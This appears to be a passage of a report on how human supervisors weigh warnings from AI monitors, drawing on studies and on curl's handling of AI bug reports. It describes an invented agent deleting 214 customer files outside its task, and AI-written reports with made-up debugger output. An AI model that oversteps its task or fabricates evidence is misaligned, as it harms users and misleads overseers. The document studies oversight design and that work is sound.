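In the first experiment, 180 people said how many hours a year they would volunteer for environmental work. A human or AI boss then recommended 416 hours, and they could change their answer. On average, people moved 67% of the way to the recommendation with a human boss and 34% with an AI boss, although the difference was no longer quite significant after adjustment for age, gender and familiarity with AI. In a second experiment, 172 students chose how many steps to walk for charity, and the figures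 were 64% and 45%.

Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to evaluation apprehension, the worry that someone will think badly of you. Participants worried less about an AI's opinion of them. They followed the AI boss's advice more when the boss seemed more human, or when they tended to see machines as human-like.

The numbers do not apply to a supervisor receiving a warning, because the supervisor has authority over the AI. People also tend to worry less about a subordinate's opinion than a boss's, so the gap may be smaller. The explanation may still partly apply, however. A manager who ignores a colleague's warning has to face that colleague the next day, and may have to explain the decision if the warning proves right. An AI monitor's warning lacks this social pressure, which helps human warnings get a hearing whether or not they are correct.

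The advice also concerned how many hours a person ought to volunteer, which nobody can look up, whereas a supervisor can often check whether an agent deleted a file. Giving a monitor a name and a friendly manner might raise compliance, as it did in the experiments, but probably for false warnings as well as true ones.

### When people prefer the AI

Algorithm aversion is not universal. Kahn and colleagues found that military cadets responded similarly to an AI and a human analyst. *Leader Reaction Mechanisms to Employee-Generative AI Suggestions* (Han, Ma and Zong, 2025) reviews research in which decision-makers were more willing to take AI advice on tasks that depend on data, but preferred employees' advice when the risks were high. It also cites work suggesting that leaders who understand how an algorithm works may come to appreciate it.

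A developer might find an embarrassing correction easier to accept from an AI than from a junior colleague. Han and colleagues describe leaders who reject a subordinate's advice because it implies that they are incompetent. The evidence conflicts on who would respond this way. Han and colleagues cite research suggesting that leaders who often compare themselves with others prefer AI advice because it avoids conflict, but in the experiment on 192 managers, those who seldom make such comparisons were more open to AI. Han and colleagues' own paper is a plan for five studies and has no results yet.

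Together, these experiments give little reason to expect a general bias for or against AI. Supervisors may well accept an AI's warning about a wrong dose or a failing test. They are more likely to resist an accusation against a person, a disputed estimate or an ethical objection. An experiment showing that people prefer warnings attributed to a human does not show that they decide better as a result, because those warnings can also be wrong.

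### How an error changes later responses

After seeing the same mistake, people may discount a computer's advice more than a person's. *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* cites several studies suggesting that this happens after any inaccuracy, even when the computer is highly reliable, because people expect computers to be perfect. In one experiment it describes, people still preferred their own predictions of students' grades after learning that an algorithm's were consistently better.

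A supervisor can reasonably trust a monitor less after an error, and how much less depends on what the supervisor already knows about it. Suppose a developer thinks a new monitor is equally likely to be good, with 90% of its warnings right, or poor, with 40% right. Before any warning, the developer should expect 65% to be right. If the first warning is false, the chance that the monitor is good drops to about 14%, and the developer should expect only 47% of later warnings to be right. But if the monitor has already been right 900 times out of 1,000, another error lowers its record from 90% to 89.9%.

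An early false alarm can greatly reduce supervisors' trust in a new system, while one more should hardly affect their trust in an established one. Supervisors can only make this distinction if they know the system's record. A developer who remembers yesterday's embarrassing mistake but has never seen the other 1,000 results will treat an established monitor like a new one.

Supervisors also have good reason to treat an AI's error differently from a person's. Software that misreads a certain kind of log may do so every time, whereas a tired colleague may misread one log and get the next one right. It therefore makes sense to distrust the AI's warnings about that kind of log, but the error doesn't justify distrusting all its warnings, or all warnings from any AI.

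### How AI reports lost and regained credit at curl

Open-source software offers a public record of how a whole class of sources can lose credibility. Anyone can report a fault in a project such as curl, and its maintainers, often volunteers, decide whether the report is right and what to do about it. curl also used to pay a "bug bounty" of $500 to $10,000 for security flaws.

*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covers a talk by Stenberg about what happened when language models made such reports easy to write. In a May 2025 report, the sender claimed to have found a new attack on curl and included a demonstration and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. Stenberg spent far too long on it before discovering that the function it named did not exist and the debugger output was fake.

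Several sources give the share of security reports that the curl team confirmed as real vulnerabilities.

| Period | Confirmed share |
|---|---|
| Before the flood of AI reports | About 1 in 6 |
| Mid-2025 | About 5% |
| Early 2026 | 1 in 20 or 30 |
| April 2026 | 15% to 16% |

The figure for mid-2025 comes from *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), which also classes roughly 20% of the reports from that time as "AI slop", meaning fluent reports of problems that don't exist. Most invalid reports therefore had other causes, such as honest mistakes or undetected AI use. A maintainer who blamed every bad report on AI would have exaggerated the problem.

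Stenberg tried to make the source of reports visible by asking reporters on a form whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Bans failed because people could open new accounts, and public shaming only partly worked. The project closed the bounty at the start of 2026.

During the same period, the curl team accepted good findings from AI. In the autumn of 2025, Joshua Rogers, a security researcher, sent the team a long list of possible faults found with AI-assisted tools. Stenberg called them "Actually truly awesome findings," as quoted in Willison's *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*. *A new breed of analyzers* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that the team made about 50 separate fixes from the list, roughly a quarter of it. The rest included false positives and issues too minor to pursue. By May 2026, AI tools had led to 200 to 300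 fixes in curl.

Stenberg's team had learned to distrust unverified reports from strangers, not AI in general, and it kept using AI tools that produced results. The flood of bad reports still hurt honest reporters, because every way of limiting it also made good reports harder to submit.

The reports then improved quickly. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem, although almost every security report now involved AI. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. AI reports still kept their bad reputation, and in November Stenberg was still correcting people who believed that invented reports were overwhelming curl.

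A useful cue can stop working. In 2025, excessive politeness, perfect English and endless bullet points helped Stenberg recognise worthless reports. A year later, AI had helped to write nearly all reports, so the good ones had those features too. A maintainer who still rejected reports that sounded like AI would have rejected almost every report.

As the reports improved, their number became a problem. Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, quotes Stenberg as saying in May that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) cites a news report in which Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained that duplicate AI-generated reports had made its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". Even correct warnings can make people less willing to hear from a source when many people send the same one.

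### AI reports in 101 projects

curl is one unusually careful project. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*, examined 120,918 reports of bugs in 101 open-source projects, dating from January 2024 to September 2026. They used language models to classify the reports, and reviewers settled cases where the models disagreed. They identified 3,000 reports that involved AI. In 2,508 of them, a person had met the problem and used AI to help investigate or describe it. In 396, the AI had found the problem first.

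Reports of problems that people had found with AI's help each drew 0.46 more maintainer actions, such as trying to reproduce the fault or reviewing a fix, than other reports in the same project and quarter. Reports of problems that an AI had found drew 0.93 fewer. Maintainers had confirmed 25.5% of the AI's discoveries, rejected about 12%, and reached no clear verdict on the other 62%.

This could be algorithm aversion, but the reports also differed in content. About half of the AI's discoveries came from reading source code. Only 14% came from ordinary use of the software, compared with 70% of the problems people reported with AI's help. Stenberg similarly observes that AI tools tend to find faults in curl that no user has ever run into. A maintainer with limited time may be right to start with a fault that is already bothering someone. To separate the two explanations, researchers would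 have to put different names on identical reports, as Commerford and colleagues did.

### Sending the warning in the AI's own name

The simplest option is to send the AI's warning directly and say which system it came from, so that supervisors can learn what that system is good at. In November 2026, curl received an automated email from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for checking open-source software, with the subject line "Disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities in curl". The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the fix proposed for the remaining one would have created the flaw it was meant to remove.

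Of the scanner's 45 reports, 11% identified a security flaw and 91% identified a real fault of some kind. The first figure was lower partly because the team had recently raised its bar for calling something a vulnerability. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. The team could see this pattern and allow for it because all 45 reports came from one named source. The pattern would have been much harder to see if 45 strangers had each submitted one finding as their own.

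The disadvantage is that supervisors may give the AI's findings less weight, as the auditors did. An organisation might try to avoid this by putting an employee's name on the findings. If the employee has not checked them, this misleads supervisors about the source and would make them more likely to act on false warnings as well as true ones.

### Having a person vouch for it

A person who vouches for a warning can provide the filtering that managers value in secondhand reports. Liu and colleagues reported 53 AI-discovered bugs after making sure that others could reproduce them, verifying the AI's claims, and taking responsibility for answering questions. Maintainers confirmed 37 of the 53 (70%), compared with 25.5% of the AI-discovered reports in the main study. They confirmed 95% of the 39 reports that received a definite verdict.

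The comparison suggests that careful vouching helps, but it was not an experiment. The researchers chose which bugs to report, and they may have been better than the average reporter at finding and describing them. Their checking could also have raised the success rate by removing bad reports, without making maintainers more likely to believe good ones.

Putting a person's name on a warning helps only if that person understands it. Stenberg described maintainers who asked reporters a question and got an AI's apology back, which meant they were talking to "a proxy for a bot". He now asks reporters to write the first paragraph themselves, explaining in a few sentences what the problem is and what harm it could do. Someone who cannot write that paragraph does not understand the flaw well enough to report it. An organisation could ask the same of an employee who forwards an AI's warning.

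Knowing that an expert reported a finding is not enough to judge how serious it is. According to Stenberg's weekly email of June 12, 2026, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl, presumably with OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues. At the time of the email, the curl team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

Some projects vet the contributor rather than the finding. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) describes trust systems in which an existing member must vouch for newcomers before they can contribute. These systems keep out strangers who send junk, but they delay newcomers with real discoveries, and a trusted member can still forward an AI's mistake.

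Vouching also moves work from one person to another. In the worked example, where a company monitors 10,000 agent runs a day, the strict setting produced 85 warnings a day. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, vouching for all of them would take about 21 hours a day, or roughly three full-time employees. The sensitive setting, with 543 warnings, would need about 17 employees. Most organisations could afford this only for warnings that would lead to drastic action, such as suspending an employee or shutting down a service.

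### Having a second system confirm it

Confirmation can mean that another AI agrees or that a test makes the problem happen, and the evidence is much better for tests. Programmers call such a test a reproducer, a script that anyone can run to trigger the fault. In Liu and colleagues' data, the odds that maintainers would confirm a report were 2.25 times as high when the reporter had used AI to reproduce or test the problem, after adjusting for other features of the report. Using AI to write the report made no clear difference.

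AI-made reproducers need checking as well. Maintainers rejected 23.5% of them, compared with 5.1% of others. The fake debugger output in the curl report of May 2025 also looked like confirmation. A test adds credibility when the receiver, or a system the receiver controls, runs it and checks the result, because a transcript of a test that someone else claims to have run is only another claim in the message.

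An AI's recheck of its own findings is weaker evidence. Mythos's report on curl stated that the system had rechecked every candidate finding against the source code. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but after several hours of work the curl team agreed with only one. Three were false positives that described behaviour already covered in the documentation, and the other was an ordinary bug. The recheck missed these errors because they depended on what curl's developers intended and what they count as a security problem.

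A separate model might catch more of these errors if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. But its agreement with the first model may not persuade supervisors. In *The Valuation of Social Media Voice*, participants valued a proposal more highly when it reflected one person's opinion than when it reflected a group's. A label reading "three models agree" would need its own trial before anyone relied on it.

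The report of the most serious recent flaw in curl came from a named person and included a working test. In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a fault, found with OSS Scanner, that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The report included a complete environment for reproducing the attack. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks. A working test can convince a supervisor that a problem exists, but someone still has to judge how much it matters. The November batch from the same scanner also came with reproducers, yet most of those faults were trivial, and 11 were still waiting for a fix when Stenberg wrote about them.

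## Choosing what the warning says and who hears it

Whoever runs an AI system can usually reword its warnings by editing its instructions or a message template, and can choose whether each warning goes to one person or a whole team. These changes take little effort and affect every later warning. Their benefit is easy to misjudge, because wording that makes supervisors act on more warnings doesn't necessarily help them act on the right ones.

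Suppose the strict monitor in the worked example sends its usual 35 true warnings and 50 false ones a day. The company tries two new wordings, with these invented results.

| Wording | True warnings acted on | False warnings acted on | Share of all warnings acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21 of 35 | 15 of 50 | 42% |
| More forceful | 28 of 35 | 25 of 50 | 62% |
| More informative | 28 of 35 | 5 of 50 | 39% |

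With either new wording, supervisors catch seven more problems a day. They also make ten more needless interventions with the forceful wording and ten fewer with the informative one. A company that looked only at the last column would choose the forceful wording and think the informative one had made things slightly worse.

Research on how managers respond to employees mostly measures endorsement, so it can't separate these two effects. Experiments on AI advice often can, because the researchers know when the advice is right.

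### Directness and politeness

A direct warning states the problem and what should change, while an indirect one hints or asks, as in "It might be worth another look at the recent file operations." Lam, Lee and Sui (2019), in *Say it as it is*, tested two rival predictions about which works better on managers. *Say what you need to say*, a business-school summary of this research, explains that managers may feel threatened when a subordinate challenges them openly, but may also understand a direct message better and spend more time thinking about it.

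The researchers ran one experiment and two field studies. In the two U.S. studies, managers endorsed direct suggestions more often when the speaker was credible. In the third, in China, they did so when the speaker was polite. Directness therefore seems to help only when something else makes the manager willing to listen. Each result comes from only one country, so it may not hold in others.

Later work gives some support to the indirect approach. In *Challenging the status quo in a non‐challenging way*, Lam and Romney studied employees who phrased their suggestions as questions. In a field study of 373 employees and 178 leaders at a transportation company, and in an experiment with 243 full-time workers, leaders endorsed suggestions more when they were phrased as questions, because the questions gave them a greater sense of power. The effect was strongest with dominant leaders.

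A warning can combine the two approaches by stating the problem directly and asking the supervisor to decide what to do, as in "The agent has deleted 214 customer files. Do you want to pause it?" This makes the problem clear and leaves the decision to the supervisor. Phrasing the problem as a question too ("Could some files be missing?") would make the warning less clear.

The argument from clarity should apply fully to AI warnings, since a supervisor who gets 85 messages a day has little time to interpret hints. The argument from threat probably applies less because a monitor can't take the supervisor's job, though its warning may still imply that the supervisor approved something dangerous.

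Direct wording is unlikely to make supervisors act on warnings from a monitor they already distrust. Such a monitor can still state directly what it observed and make clear what it inferred. Supervisors can check "the agent deleted 214 files" against the log, but "the agent should not have deleted them" is a judgement that may be wrong.

Politeness also counts for less when it takes no effort. Wang, Lin and Guo (2024), in *How voicer humility influences managerial voice endorsement*, argue that managers give a humble employee's challenge more credit because they don't expect humble people to make one. A language model can be humble in every message, so a supervisor learns nothing from its humility. Politeness can even count against a message, as it did for a time with AI-written reports to curl. It is probably enough for an AI warning to avoid blame and leave out compliments.

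### Problems, improvements and proposed fixes

*The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) distinguishes challenging voice, which aims to change an accepted policy or practice, from supportive voice, which defends one. The Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication* summarises the paper's three studies. In data from 281 restaurants, employees who challenged policies tended to get worse performance ratings, and those who supported them got better ones. In an experiment, 45 business students and professionals played managers and read what an employee had said. They rated the challenger as less loyal and more threatening than the supporter, and were less likely to accept the challenger's ideas. In the third study, 51 teams of four students decided how to supply a bookstore chain's new music department, and team leaders again tended to endorse challengers less.

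Newer research supports this. AlphaGalileo's *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line* describes two studies in which managers saw employees who challenged them as threats to their leadership and gave more power to those who supported them.

Nearly every AI warning is a challenge, because it implies that a prescription, a program or a decision should change. Some of the penalty Burris found may not apply to software, since a monitor has no loyalty for a supervisor to doubt. A supervisor could still feel threatened if they wrote the code or approved the plan that the monitor flags.

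A second distinction is between promotive voice, which means suggesting ways to improve things, and prohibitive voice, which means pointing out what could cause harm in order to prevent it (MacMillan, 2020). Managers can find either one challenging. In *Understanding managerial response to employee voice*, Zhang, Liang and Li (2020) surveyed 353 employee-supervisor pairs in two phases and found that leaders were more receptive to promotive voice. Prohibitive voice was associated with leader receptiveness only when the employee was an expert or the leader scored high on authentic leadership, a style that includes openness and a fair hearing for opposing views.

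A good relationship with a supervisor may not make a warning more likely to be accepted. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships*, leaders were no more receptive to challenging messages from employees they felt close to, although researchers had expected them to be. This is mildly encouraging for AI systems, which can build a record of expertise more easily than a friendship.

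The preference for improvements works against safety warnings in particular. When a manager prevents an accident by acting on a warning, people see only the delay, whereas everyone can see the benefit of a suggestion that speeds up deliveries. A warning also tends to imply that somebody has made a mistake. But Zhang and colleagues' survey can't show that framing alone caused the difference, because the employees' warnings may have been less accurate or harder to act on than their suggestions.

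Adding a proposed fix to a warning is safer than presenting the danger as an opportunity, because it gives the supervisor something constructive without hiding the danger. "File handling could be more efficient" would probably annoy fewer people than "The agent is deleting customer records", but it leaves out the reason to hurry.

Some evidence suggests that this helps human speakers. *Effects of message, source, and context on evaluations of employee* (2012) describes three laboratory studies that varied, among other things, whether an employee recommended a solution and whether the message was framed positively or negatively. At least one of these two features affected how people rated the employee's performance. Most effects were indirect, through how much people liked the employee, what motives they saw and how constructive the message seemed. *To speak up effectively or often?* treats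 feasibility and a clear rationale as part of a suggestion's quality. Both papers concern ratings of the speaker rather than action on the problem.

AI warnings carry the further risk that the suggested fix is wrong, as happened with one of the fixes Anthropic's scanner sent to curl. A supervisor who notices a bad fix may also dismiss a correct warning, and a neat fix may make a false warning easier to accept. It therefore makes sense to keep the fix separate from the finding and to propose a first step that the supervisor can easily undo, such as pausing the run.

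Suggesting how to check a warning may be more useful than suggesting a repair. Under the strict setting in the worked example, a 15-minute check was worthwhile only for losses above about $48. If the warning tells the developer exactly where to look and the check takes two minutes, it is worthwhile for any loss above about $6.50. This helps whether the warning is true or false, because the developer finds out which it is.

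### Public and private warnings

Isaakyan, Sherf and colleagues (2021), in *Keeping It Between Us*, compared concerns that employees raised publicly with concerns they raised privately. Managers were less likely to endorse the public ones, because a public challenge threatened their image. Agreeing in public may make a manager look as though they should have seen the problem already, so they have a reason to defend themselves whether or not the concern is right.

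This threat could come from the speaker or from the audience. The threat from the speaker is probably smaller when the speaker is an AI. The World Economic Forum (2021) describes an experiment in which 170 people imagined booking a clinic visit for haemorrhoids, and those who imagined a robot receptionist felt less embarrassed than those who imagined a human one. According to the same article, the presence of other people, even imagined, can cause embarrassment. A warning that only the supervisor sees may therefore be less embarrassing from an AI than from a colleague, but if the AI posts it in a team channel, colleagues still see it.

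In *Shame or Anger?*, Liao, Ren and colleagues (2026) report a scenario experiment in which negative performance feedback caused employees more shame when it came from a leader and more anger when it came from an AI. They suggest that employees see AI feedback as rigid, insensitive to circumstances and impossible to argue with. The feedback in this study came from above, whereas a supervisor has authority over the monitor and can close its warning, which an angry supervisor may do. A warning that mentions relevant circumstances and lets the supervisor correct it might cause less anger, but the study did not test this.

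The closest test of an AI that disagrees in public comes from South Korea. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports on 96 people in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" who disagreed with them. Each group used an online chat to make two company decisions, such as whom to promote. In some groups, a language model challenged the majority's view. It posted after every eight messages, asked questions instead of stating counterarguments, and used persuasive rather than confrontational language, according to the full paper, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026).

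Even with this careful wording, the AI's messages did not change the decisions, which matched the seniors' preferences in 80% of cases across all conditions, including the groups without AI. Seniors discounted the messages because no human had written them, but juniors felt less isolated and more satisfied with the process. Since every AI message was public, the experiment can't show whether seniors would have listened more in private. It also tested matters of opinion, and a public message with proof that files are missing might be more effective.

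In another condition, juniors could send the model a private objection, and it would post a paraphrase as its own view. They took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied, partly because they watched the seniors dismiss their ideas as machine output. An organisation that wants to protect a worried employee should therefore be wary of presenting their concern as an AI warning, because the concern may lose the little weight that a human name would have given it.

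An AI's lack of social pressure is also a problem when it gives feedback in private. *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (2026) observes that people don't grant an AI agent the social authority to change their behaviour, so they find its feedback easier to ignore. The paper cites a study of an agent that collected complaints about people who talked too much in meetings. Participants liked confiding in the agent, but those who talked too much did not change.

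An audience can sometimes put pressure on a person to act on a warning. *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025), a study of AI agents for meetings, found that participants wanted the agent to intervene privately, but it also cites research in which people who dominated meetings spoke less when a display showed everyone's speaking times to the whole group, without singling anyone out. The form of public criticism also matters. PsyPost's *New study shows that a robot's feedback can shape human relationships* describes an experiment in which people took spoken disagreement from a human-like robot more seriously than gestures from a lamp-like one, but the human-like robot's criticism also harmed the relationship between the people present.

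On balance, a warning about one person's decision should go to that person first, privately and plainly, and a permanent record should show that it arrived. A team can see totals, such as the number of open warnings, without seeing whose they are. Danger can override the need for privacy. If a pump is about to give a patient ten times the right dose, everyone who could stop it should hear the warning, even if it embarrasses someone.

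### Evidence and explanations

An AI warning can include evidence, a conclusion and the reasoning that connects them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested these parts separately. They asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Nine of the ten groups, each with about 72 people, saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, and the tenth worked without help.

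The main results come from 280 difficult sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | About the same | About the same |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse |
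| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse |

The full explanation helped most when the AI was right but misled people when it was wrong. Quoted evidence helped less when the AI was right but did no harm when it was wrong (the small rise from 61.5% to 64.0% could easily be chance). It was the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy overall. It helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while the AI's reasoning and verdict made them more likely to accept both. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, describes the danger as "spoon-feeding" people an answer with a persuasive explanation until they always defer to the AI.

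The evidence may have worked because people could trust it even when the AI's conclusion was wrong. The quotations were copied word for word from web pages, as the instructions guaranteed. Log entries that a language model retypes from memory may not be accurate. The curl team, for example, received a report containing invented debugger output. Ordinary software should therefore copy the evidence in a warning from the log or the patient's record and include a link to the original.

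A supervisor who receives a warning already knows that the AI suspects a problem, so the warning can't leave out the verdict entirely. But Jain and colleagues found no significant over-reliance when people saw the verdict alone, only when it came with the evidence and reasoning, or with a confidence score. A reasonable design would state the suspicion in one sentence, show the evidence and keep the AI's longer argument behind a link. A company could weaken the implied verdict further by mixing some randomly chosen, unflagged runs into the same review queue. Supervisors would then know that some cases were there only for inspection, but they would have more to read.

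This advice depends on how often the AI is right. If a monitor is right 95% of the time, the full explanation would mislead people in few cases and help them in many, so a company might prefer it. The benefits also changed as people gained experience. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, unassisted accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and the version with the verdict, reasoning and confidence now made people less accurate than no help.

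A larger project found a similar danger in tasks closer to AI monitoring. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on eight sets of questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. Some people worked alone. Others saw up to three answers from an AI, each with a short rationale, or worked through a list of smaller questions that the AI had mostly answered.

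| | No AI help | Three candidate answers | Smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Correct where the AI alone was wrong | 36.7% or 36.2% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Correct on detailed unsafe plans | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

The second row has two figures for people without help because each method used a different AI model. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people with help caught far fewer of the AI's mistakes. The share of unsafe plans they missed also rose, from about 10% to 19% or 15%. They did better on safe plans, but that doesn't make up for the misses when their job is to catch dangerous ones.

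These comparisons between conditions don't prove that the help caused the difference, but they cast doubt on the popular remedy of listing several explanations and letting the supervisor choose. Shi and colleagues showed the candidates in random order and hid the AI's confidence in them. Even so, when the AI's top answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% on a set about values. A warning that lists an innocent explanation should also include a way to test it.

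### Confidence and past accuracy

Lester and colleagues found that a certainty chart helped pharmacists with false alarms, which seems at odds with the over-reliance that Jain and colleagues found. These results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish between information that varies between warnings and information that stays the same.

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared the two. They asked 272 people to predict whether individual Californians earned more than $80,000, using details such as age, education and working hours. After ten practice cases, each person judged 40 more and learned after each one whether they were right. An AI helper was right on 32 of the 40, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 80%.

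| What people saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction, plus a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Prediction, plus the AI's confidence in that case | 82.5% |
| Prediction, plus its overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Telling people the AI's overall accuracy made them follow it more but didn't significantly improve their scores. Compared with seeing only the prediction, it raised the odds of following correct advice by about 32% and of following wrong advice by about 33%. The second estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant, but similar increases would be expected because people can't tell from overall accuracy which predictions are wrong.

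The case-by-case figures did give such a clue, but it was sometimes misleading. Behzad and colleagues had chosen the eight wrong predictions so that the AI had low confidence in four and high confidence in the other four. People who saw the figures were less likely to follow the low-confidence predictions and more likely to follow the high-confidence ones. Confidence scores therefore help supervisors only to the extent that they are lower for false warnings than for true ones.

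This may explain why confidence scores did poorly in Jain and colleagues' study. All 280 difficult sentences had low confidence, so the score could do little to separate them. Their fact-checker's confidence was fairly accurate. Behzad and colleagues gave people feedback after every decision, which may also have taught them how much weight to give the figures. Supervisors seldom get feedback that quickly.

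Supervisors still need to know the overall PPV, but once they do, repeating it in every warning adds nothing. The PPV for that kind of warning is more informative, because a monitor's warnings may be mostly right about suspicious payments and mostly wrong about deleted files. An operator should also give the counts ("25 of the last 60"), so that supervisors can see when a figure is based on only a few cases.

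Standard disclaimers such as "AI can make mistakes" have the same weakness as a general accuracy figure, because they apply equally to correct and false warnings. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short passages of advice with or without a disclaimer. The disclaimer's position and prominence did not significantly change how much people said it influenced them, and some took it as a sign of honesty that made the AI more trustworthy. Phrases that added urgency or appealed to experts did not raise trust. The study is small, and its main measure is doubtful because people who saw no disclaimer still rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as those who saw one.

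### A vague warning, rewritten

Here is an invented warning of a common kind, which a monitor posts in a team's shared channel.

> Critical issue detected. The agent may have performed potentially unsafe file operations. Immediate review is strongly recommended. This message is AI-generated and may be inaccurate.

A developer can't tell from this warning what happened, how to check it or how it differs from yesterday's. A better version would go privately to the developer responsible for the run.

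> Run 4127 deleted 214 files from the customer archive at 14:02. Its task was to compress old invoices, and its instructions do not mention deletion. The command is in lines 88 to 91 of the log, copied below. The deletion is harmless if the files were temporary copies, which you can check in about two minutes by comparing the folder with last night's backup. Of the last 60 warnings about unrequested deletions, 25 were right. The run is still going. Do you want to pause it while you check? You can resume it without losing work.

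Each change has some support, though much of it comes from human speakers or from tasks other than monitoring.

| Change | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| Names the run, the files and the time | Lam, Lee and Sui found that managers endorse direct messages more often from credible or polite speakers |
| Drops "critical", "immediate" and "strongly" | In Todkar's small study, urgency and similar cues did not raise trust, and they would suit a false warning equally well |
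| Copies the command from the log | Jain and colleagues found that quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong |
| Gives an innocent explanation and a way to test it | Shi and colleagues found that people seldom picked the right alternative from a list |
| Replaces the disclaimer with the record for this kind of warning | Behzad and colleagues found that accuracy on similar cases improved decisions, while overall accuracy alone did not |
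| Proposes a first step as a question | Lam and Romney found that questions increased endorsement, especially by dominant leaders |
| Goes to one developer | Isaakyan and colleagues found that managers endorse private concerns more readily than public ones |

The sentence about the agent's instructions is the riskiest part because its reasoning could make a false warning more convincing. But without it, the developer might not see why the deletion is suspicious. The developer can at least check it quickly against the instructions.

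Nobody has tested this combination, but a company could do so by giving each wording to a random half of its supervisors. It should compare the shares of true and false warnings that each group acts on, as in the table at the start of this section. Detecting a rise from 60% to 80% for true warnings would take about 160 true warnings, which the strict setting produces in roughly five days. The test should run longer than that, because each supervisor tends to respond to warnings in similar ways and a new format may attract attention for a week just because it is new.

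## Choosing when to interrupt and how often

Even a well-worded warning can fail if it reaches a developer who has moved on to other work or who already has 80 others to read. Organisations often call this alarm fatigue and respond by sending fewer warnings, which helps with only some of its causes.

### Three causes of alarm fatigue

Overload means that warnings demand more time or attention than the supervisor has. Habituation means that someone responds less to a warning after seeing it many times, even if it is usually right. Learned distrust comes from false alarms, and it can lead people to answer only the share of warnings they expect to be true. Newton and colleagues note that some researchers attribute alert fatigue to overload and others to desensitisation. The junior doctors they interviewed described both. Some paid attention again after making a mistake, but they tended to go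 back to clicking through alerts once nothing had gone wrong for a while.

An organisation can look for each cause in its own records.

| Cause | Sign in the records | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Responses get worse when many warnings arrive together and recover on quiet days | Send fewer at once, make each check quicker or add reviewers |
| Habituation | Responses to one type of warning decline as a supervisor sees more of it, although it is right as often as before | Stop repeating it, or change how and where it appears |
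| Learned distrust | Responses follow the warning's recent record, even when few warnings arrive | Make the warning more accurate and show supervisors the new record |

The wrong remedy can make things worse. Adding reviewers won't restore trust when most warnings are false, because the new reviewers will soon learn that too. A striking design may draw more attention to a warning that doesn't deserve it. Better accuracy does little for a nurse who has no time to read the warnings.

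Overload and distrust often occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In the review of wearable monitors by Shaw and colleagues, 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerting reported mainly negative effects, and some staff had switched alarms off. Those alarms were numerous and often false, so either overload or distrust could explain the staff's response. A company could test for overload by halving the number of warnings for a random half of its supervisors while keeping the share of correct ones the same. If that group's responses improve, overload was probably part of the problem.

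### Why people ignore late warnings

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) describes what happened when Facebook changed the timing of warnings from its static analysis tools, which look for bugs in code without running it. Engineers fixed 0% of the findings when they received them as a list outside their normal work, and 70% when a bot posted them as comments on changes the engineers were submitting for review.

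The cost rule for checking warnings helps explain the difference, because delay makes checking more expensive. A developer who wrote the code this morning might check a warning in five minutes. Three weeks later, the same check might take 45 minutes because the developer has to remember how the code works. At $80 an hour, and with 41% of warnings correct, the early check is worthwhile if ignoring a correct warning would cost more than about $16, and the late check only if it would cost more than about $146.

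Checking a late warning can also prevent less damage, because some of it may already have happened. The decision may be harder to reverse too, if colleagues have built on the code or a patient has gone home with the prescription. It may therefore be reasonable for a supervisor to ignore a late warning, even if it would have been worth checking a day earlier.

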